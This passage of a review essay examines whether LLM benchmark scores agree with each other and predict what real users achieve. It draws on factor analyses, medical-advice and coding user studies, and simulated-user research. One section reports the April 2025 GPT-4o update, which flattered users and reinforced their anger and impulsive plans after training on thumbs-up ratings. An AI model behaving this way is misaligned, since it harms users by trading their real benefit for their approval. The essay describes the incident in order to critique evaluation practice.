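The first number, g, roughly measures general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at competition mathematics and web research.

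Zeng and Papailiopoulos have two kinds of evidence for this structure. They hid some of the scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, and the error was lowest with two. They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps:

| Benchmarks | Models | Variation explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
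| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The claim that two factors explain over 90% of the variation is based on these small blocks. Five factors can reproduce any table of six models perfectly, so two would explain much of the variation even in random scores. The test with hidden scores is better evidence because it uses the whole table and can provide evidence against adding more factors.

Other studies also find one dominant factor. It explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). But some pairs of tests can still disagree. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet scores on one of the five, the coding test HumanEval, had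 a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the five. That correlation may rest on very few models, since the study included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

### Predicting the missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the two-factor structure to build BenchPress, a program that predicts missing scores in the table. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Removing the other benchmarks in the same category, such as all other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics score, did not measurably change the error. This suggests that the agreement is not just between near-copies of the same test.

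The five benchmarks that best predicted the rest were GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), Codeforces (a programming contest), and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points across a model's scores.

That figure is somewhat optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks from the same table they used to measure the error, and they counted the known scores as predictions with no error. Models have 31 scores on average, so including up to five errors of zero per model noticeably lowers the median. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier and five known scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, although they again counted the known scores as having no error.

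An error of four or five points matters little when one model is far ahead, but a lot when two are close. BenchPress's predictions put models in the right order on a benchmark this often:

| Pairs of models included | Order correct |
|---|---|
| All pairs that are not tied | 83.8% |
| At least two points apart | 88.0% |
| At least five points apart | 92.1% |

About 23% of the pairs were less than five points apart. The first and last rows imply that the predictions ordered these close pairs correctly only about 56% of the time, little better than chance. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are medians across benchmarks rather than averages over all pairs. The 92.1% figure is therefore good evidence that a few tests can separate a strong model from a weak one, but not that they can separate two leading models.

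### Predicting what people prefer

Agreement among closed tests would be more useful if it extended to people's judgements of open-ended answers. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using questions from existing benchmarks. They collected questions that people had written on the web and matched each one to the most similar benchmark item, which produced a test of 4,000 items with known answers. About 31% of the items are trivia questions, and another 21% are exam questions from MMLU.

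MixEval's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with their Chatbot Arena ratings, and MixEval-Hard, a harder subset of 1,000 items, reached 0.96. The agreement is striking because Arena's visitors vote on conversations about anything they like, while MixEval contained no letters, advice or stories to grade. A closed-ended test can therefore rank very different models much as voters do.

However, scores on most of the individual benchmarks that Ni and colleagues examined agreed much less closely with voters' preferences. BoolQ uses real Google queries and covers topics close to those of other web questions, but its correlation with Arena ratings was only 0.37. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.78, even though few people ask a chatbot such questions. Matching the topics of real requests is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking models as users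 would. Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast, because an easy test can't distinguish between good models.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared benchmark scores with human ratings for each type of request. They scored four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat on 160 benchmarks and subtests. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared these models' answers with GPT-3.5's on about 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations.

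In most areas, models with higher benchmark scores also got better human ratings. The exceptions were:

| Human-rated area | Relation to most benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Language assistance | None |
| Open question answering | None |
| Safety | Negative |
| Resisting prompts meant to elicit harmful or dishonest answers | Negative |

One language-assistance prompt asks the model to make "I need you to stop parking in my space" more friendly. This is very similar to a tenant asking for a calmer version of an angry letter, so the exception applies to a kind of request that people often make.

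But four models are far too few to establish either the rule or the exceptions. The four differed mainly in size, so any two scores that improve with size would correlate. Four models can also be ordered in only 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about seven would match any given human ranking exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that every human-rated category had some related benchmark was therefore almost guaranteed. They warn against over-interpreting their predictions because they had so few models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and calculates that even with 15 the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27.

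### Task types outside the table

BenchPress can only show agreement among the tests in its table. Most of the scores come from tests of mathematics, coding, agent tasks and knowledge. The table also includes some tests of instruction following and human preference, such as Chatbot Arena ratings, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not list writing or everyday advice among its main categories. A third factor for these skills could exist without affecting many of the 2,604 scores.

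*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 datasets for creative tasks such as stories, humour, metaphors and brainstorming. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation across six creative domains, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at the others. But the overall creativity score correlated at only 0.62 with MMLU-Pro (across 57 models) and 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning.

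If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 means the two tests agree on which of two models is better about 71% of the time. Random error in the creativity score is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because rankings hardly changed when Beaty and colleagues used ten items per dataset instead of 50. The scoring might explain some of it, because model judges graded 24 of the datasets and such judges have done poorly on creative writing. However, the single creativity factor also appeared when the researchers used only the datasets scored by formulas.

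Tests of professional work agree better with closed tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, four of which, including GDPval, represent paid work. All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Predicting each work benchmark from the average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variation, compared with 81% for a version with several factors.

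These results suggest that professional work does not require a quite separate ability. But the other 11 benchmarks included the remaining work tests, so the 77% does not measure only how well academic tests predict work. The remaining error was also nearly half the typical spread between models, enough to change the order of many models with similar scores.

### Why agreement falls among similar models

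A correlation depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the two tests. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability, and each adds its own independent error. If the ability has a standard deviation of σ across the models, and each error has a standard deviation of ε, the correlation between the scores is

σ² / (σ² + ε²)

With an error of 4 points on each test:

| Models compared | Spread in ability (σ) | Correlation | Pairs of models ranked the same way |
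|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | 10 | 0.86 | 83% |
| All similar | 3 | 0.36 | 62% |

Statisticians call this range restriction. The tests are equally good in both rows, but their error matters more when the models are similar. A high correlation across a wide range of models therefore doesn't show that two benchmarks will agree about the few models a buyer is considering.

The published MixEval scores show the same effect. Of the models in the main results, 34 have Arena ratings. Sorting these by MixEval-Hard score and calculating the rank correlation within groups of ten gives:

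| Position on MixEval-Hard | Range of scores | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50.3 to 64.7 | 0.92 |
| 11–20 | 42.6 to 48.3 | 0.28 |
| 21–30 | 28.4 to 42.5 | 0.94 |

The middle group spans less than six points, and test scores within it predict little about how voters rank the models. Claude 3 Haiku causes much of the drop, because voters liked it far more than its test score suggests. Without it, the correlation in that group is 0.63. All three figures are imprecise because each group has only ten models.

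Two tests can correlate weakly among similar models because they have too few items or because they measure different skills, such as recalling facts and choosing a tone. If the 4-point error comes from having too few items, making the tests four times as long would halve it and raise the correlation among the similar models from 0.36 to 0.69. Adding items will not remove the part of the disagreement that comes from measuring different skills. An evaluator can separate the causes by splitting each test into random halves and checking how well the halves agree. If the halves of one test agree much better than the two tests do, the tests measure different things.

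Including models released at different times can widen the range in the same way, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be confident that the drop was real. Someone choosing a model today compares models of about the same age, so Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window.

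### Why released models are a poor guide to training methods

Released models differ in size and data, which makes their scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Comparing two training methods on one base model removes most of these differences, and the scores may disagree on those that remain.

In a hypothetical example, a developer applies methods A and B to three base models of different strength. Method A raises scores by 2 points on closed tasks and lowers them by 4 on open-ended ones, while B does the reverse.

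| Base model | Closed: A | Closed: B | Open-ended: A | Open-ended: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 42 | 38 | 36 | 44 |
| Medium | 62 | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Strong | 82 | 78 | 76 | 84 |

Across the six models, closed and open-ended scores correlate at 0.94. But method A scores higher than method B on the closed test for every base model, while B scores higher on the open-ended test. The correlation is high because scores differ by 40 points between base models and by only a few points between methods.

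Ni and colleagues compared base models with the chat versions made from them and found that the two sets of MixEval scores had a correlation of 0.95. They infer that people's preferences may depend more on what a model learns in its first round of training than on later training. But the result could also mean that MixEval scores barely reflect what later training changes. OpenAI's labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so later training can matter a great deal to users. A developer working on later training needs a test that is sensitive to its effects, unlike the mathematics test in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

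### The claim of a "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) seem to contradict the evidence of a general factor in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose success is easy to verify, but see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Because they are discussing whether AI can automate AI research, they use "open-ended tasks" to mean long, messy projects rather than everyday requests such as writing a letter to a landlord. Their main evidence is an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents.

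The testing organisation METR reports related results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are good evidence of a gap on research tasks that need judgement. Showing that the gap is growing would require results from the same tasks over time.

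Scores can also be very highly correlated while the gap between them grows. Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 on checkable tasks, and 40, 45 and 50 on open-ended ones. The correlation is 1, but the gap grows from 10 points to 40. Correlations reflect whether models keep the same order on both kinds of task, not whether they improve equally fast on both. BenchPress's results therefore can't refute the claim of a chasm, and rejected research papers don't show that checkable tests rank models wrongly.

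Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on every test. A better study would take checkable and open-ended tasks from the same job. For a housing adviser, the checkable task might be finding the legal deadline for a repair, and the open-ended one writing the tenant's letter. Professionals would do both tasks too, so the study could measure both on the same scale, by how often a model does better than a professional. Other professionals would grade the letters without knowing who or what wrote them.

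The study would need at least ten models from each of several release dates, and enough tasks to keep random error small. If models gained on professionals faster at the checkable tasks than at the letters, the gap between the two kinds of task would be growing. If models of the same age ranked similarly on both, a buyer could still use the checkable test to choose between them. To find out whether a developer could use the checkable test to choose a training method, the study would also need several versions of one base model, each trained differently.

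GDPval already provides some of the open-ended data, since professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. A set of checkable tasks from the same 44 occupations, with professionals' results on them, is still missing.

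## Whether benchmark scores predict help to real users

A tenant who asks an assistant for advice benefits only if the assistant learns the relevant facts, gives sound advice, and the tenant acts on it. Benchmarks usually test only the advice. To test the rest, researchers have to give people a model and measure what they achieve with it.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran one of the largest such studies. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

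The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. The control group, which had no model, could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
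| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If the model users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have named one in about 47%.

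In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Participants also had trouble using the replies. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants finally listed, so people were not much better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

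The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had a better chance of a match. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better than the people using models.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' success rates, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

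They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too uniform, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing an action, and no better at naming conditions.

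These comparisons show that results from exam questions and simulated patients poorly predicted which medical problems people would handle badly. Because the comparisons cover only three models, they are much weaker evidence about whether exam scores can rank models by how much they help. HealthBench is closer to real use than an exam because it grades written replies, but like an exam, it doesn't test whether patients act on them.

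### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

MedQA's questions differ from the scenarios, which could explain part of the mismatch. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem in *ChatBench* by using the same questions for models and people. They gave paid online workers multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had them ask a chatbot for help in their own words. The dataset has 7,336 conversations about 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

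GPT-4o scored 25 points higher on MMLU questions than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when the models answered alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people used the models, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. The MMLU scores therefore ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated the difference between them for users. A company deciding whether the larger model is worth its price would need to know its lead when people use it.

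The benchmark was worse at predicting results on single questions. A model's accuracy when answering alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If working with a person made no difference, the correlation would have been at least 0.88.

Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user copying the question almost exactly, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. Many users asked something related but ambiguous. For the MMLU question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, for instance, a user might ask how many numbers are between 25 and 100, which could mean 74 or 76. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that users got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so the users' prompts caused more of the errors than their distrust did.

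People also corrected the models. With Llama, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. When people first answered without help, using a chatbot then led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had already used 30 MMLU questions in the same way, along with crosswords, summaries, metaphors and conversation. Their framework, HALIE, extends ordinary testing to cover the process as well as the final output, the user's own view as well as an outsider's, and enjoyment as well as quality. They tested four models from the GPT-3 period and collected 1,015 records of people using them.

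The model that did best alone was usually also the best assistant. But TextBabbage, the smallest model, was the least accurate on nutrition questions on its own, and people answered those questions best with its help. Some of these reversals could be due to chance because there were so few questions. In conversation, people rated TextDavinci, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, above the original GPT-3 on most qualities. But they were just as willing to keep talking to the original, perhaps because its replies were more specific to what they had said.

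### Where better models did bring better results

In some studies, people did better with models that scored higher on benchmarks. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. The programmers worked without AI, with a chatbot, or with a model that suggested code as they typed. The table shows each chatbot's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and how quickly programmers finished tasks with it.

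| Comparison | Gain on HumanEval | Programmers' gain in speed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B over CodeLlama-7B | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34B | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The model that scored higher on HumanEval was also more useful, but the gain in score was much larger than the gain in users' speed. GPT-4o showed no significant further improvement over GPT-3.5, though with about 25 to 35 people using each model, the study could easily have missed a modest one. None of the models measurably changed how many tasks people completed.

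Two larger experiments compared models by the computing used to train them, which tends to rise along with benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 models or without AI. Each tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

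In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the approach with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks such as revising a financial report, and experts graded the work from 0 to 7. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. But on analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used. The models' own unedited answers kept improving with compute, and the best averaged above 6.

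People with the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than the models produced alone. Merali concludes that users make good drafts worse, pulling them towards their own standard. They may instead have given the model less of the task than it received when working alone, as the patients and quiz-takers did. In either case, a test of the model's answers alone would have predicted a rise in quality that its users didn't achieve.

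### Experienced programmers on their own projects

Short, self-contained tasks may favour AI because they require little background knowledge. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on real work instead. Their 16 programmers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

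Becker and colleagues studied expert programmers working on code they knew well. The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%. Leading models were already doing well on coding benchmarks, but those tests don't usually require much knowledge of an existing project or code that meets its reviewers' standards. The result applies to this group, and Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed programmers in general.

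The follow-up began in August 2025, as programmers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026), which ran both trials, reports data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the original trial (between 38% shorter and 9% longer), and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits (between 15% shorter and 9% longer).

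Both intervals include no effect, but the true time savings were probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the others. AI saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the programmer withholds those four tasks, the trial measures no saving. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

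METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. The 2025 slowdown is therefore good evidence that strong benchmark scores didn't guarantee faster work then, but it isn't a reliable guide to current models, which are stronger than those in either trial.

### Approval and lasting benefit

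Asking users whether they like a model is much easier than measuring what they achieve with it. OpenAI relied partly on such approval in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that was markedly sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

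Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of them and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

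OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

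A thumbs-up or a vote on Arena shows that a user approved of an answer, but the user may not benefit from it. For example, a tenant who shows an assistant an angry draft letter to their landlord may well give a thumbs-up to "This is powerful, send it", and find out only weeks later that the letter made the landlord less willing to help.

Several of the user studies measured both approval and benefit, and found that they differed:

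| Study | What people thought | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o users were readier than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions | No better choice of action, and fewer relevant conditions named |
| Becker and colleagues | AI had saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | TextDavinci was the most helpful model for crosswords | Clearly better accuracy on one puzzle out of five |
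| Mozannar and colleagues | Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34B's suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7B's | Faster work with the 34B model |

User approval is still somewhat informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study rated GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 most helpful, and both did save time. Approval is least reliable when users can't easily see the harm, as with a confident false answer, or when the harm comes later.

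### Simulated users

Simulated users are a cheap substitute for people. A developer gives one language model a goal and has it play the user in a conversation with the model being tested. This can produce thousands of long conversations overnight, but the results are useful only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators on coding and writing. They started with real WildChat conversations and gave each simulator the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how each user behaved, for example how fully they stated a request and how they reacted to an answer. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, much as MAUVE does with texts. If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster, and M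 is the average of P and Q, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(P|M) + ½ KL(Q|M)

It is zero if both groups behave in the same ways equally often. As a baseline, the researchers compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
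| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

All 24 simulators matched real users less closely on writing, the more open-ended task, than on coding. Larger models weren't always better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Combining simulators with different habits improved the match somewhat.

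The clusters seem to reflect behaviour. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two from the same cluster, they picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the real users had talked to OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model. Real users might also have behaved differently with the newer model, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

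ChatBench tests whether simulated users lead to the right conclusions about a model. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how accurately people would answer each question with a chatbot's help. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with people's actual accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no special training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
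| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator was worse than having no user, mainly because it didn't make the mistakes people make. Training on real conversations fixed much of this, but the training and test conversations came from the same study, so a simulator for tenants would probably need training on conversations with tenants.

Other comparisons also give reason for caution. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out tasks from τ-Bench, an agent benchmark that normally uses simulated users, and concluded that simulated users were unreliable proxies for people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated an experiment on inferring a user's preferred writing style, with real people in place of simulated ones. The results were very different,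 partly because real people often settled for text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their design made the difference larger.

### What studies of people can cover

Studies with human participants measure benefit directly, but each covers only a few kinds of task. The medical study had ten scenarios, and ChatBench used only multiple-choice questions. The reports and translations in Merali's study come closest to everyday writing. None of these studies followed people long enough to learn whether the help got results, such as whether a letter got the heating repaired. The participants in the medical study weren't ill, and someone who is frightened might describe their symptoms better or worse than they did.

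The cost of these studies depends mostly on who takes part. Participants in the medical study received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Participants in the 2025 programming trial received $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 in total, to test one generation of tools.

Small differences between models are expensive to detect, even with cheap participants. With 600 responses per group, the medical study has a margin of error of nearly six points on the difference between two groups. Reducing that to two points would take about 4,700 responses per group. A study with 600 per group is large enough to show whether a model helps at all, but not to rank several leading models a point or two apart.

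Studies of people also take so long that the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. They say newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people would get better results with them. The only way to find out is to repeat the study with a current model and new participants. Other researchers can do this because Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and code. They can also repeat the study by Mozannar and colleagues, who have published their testing website.
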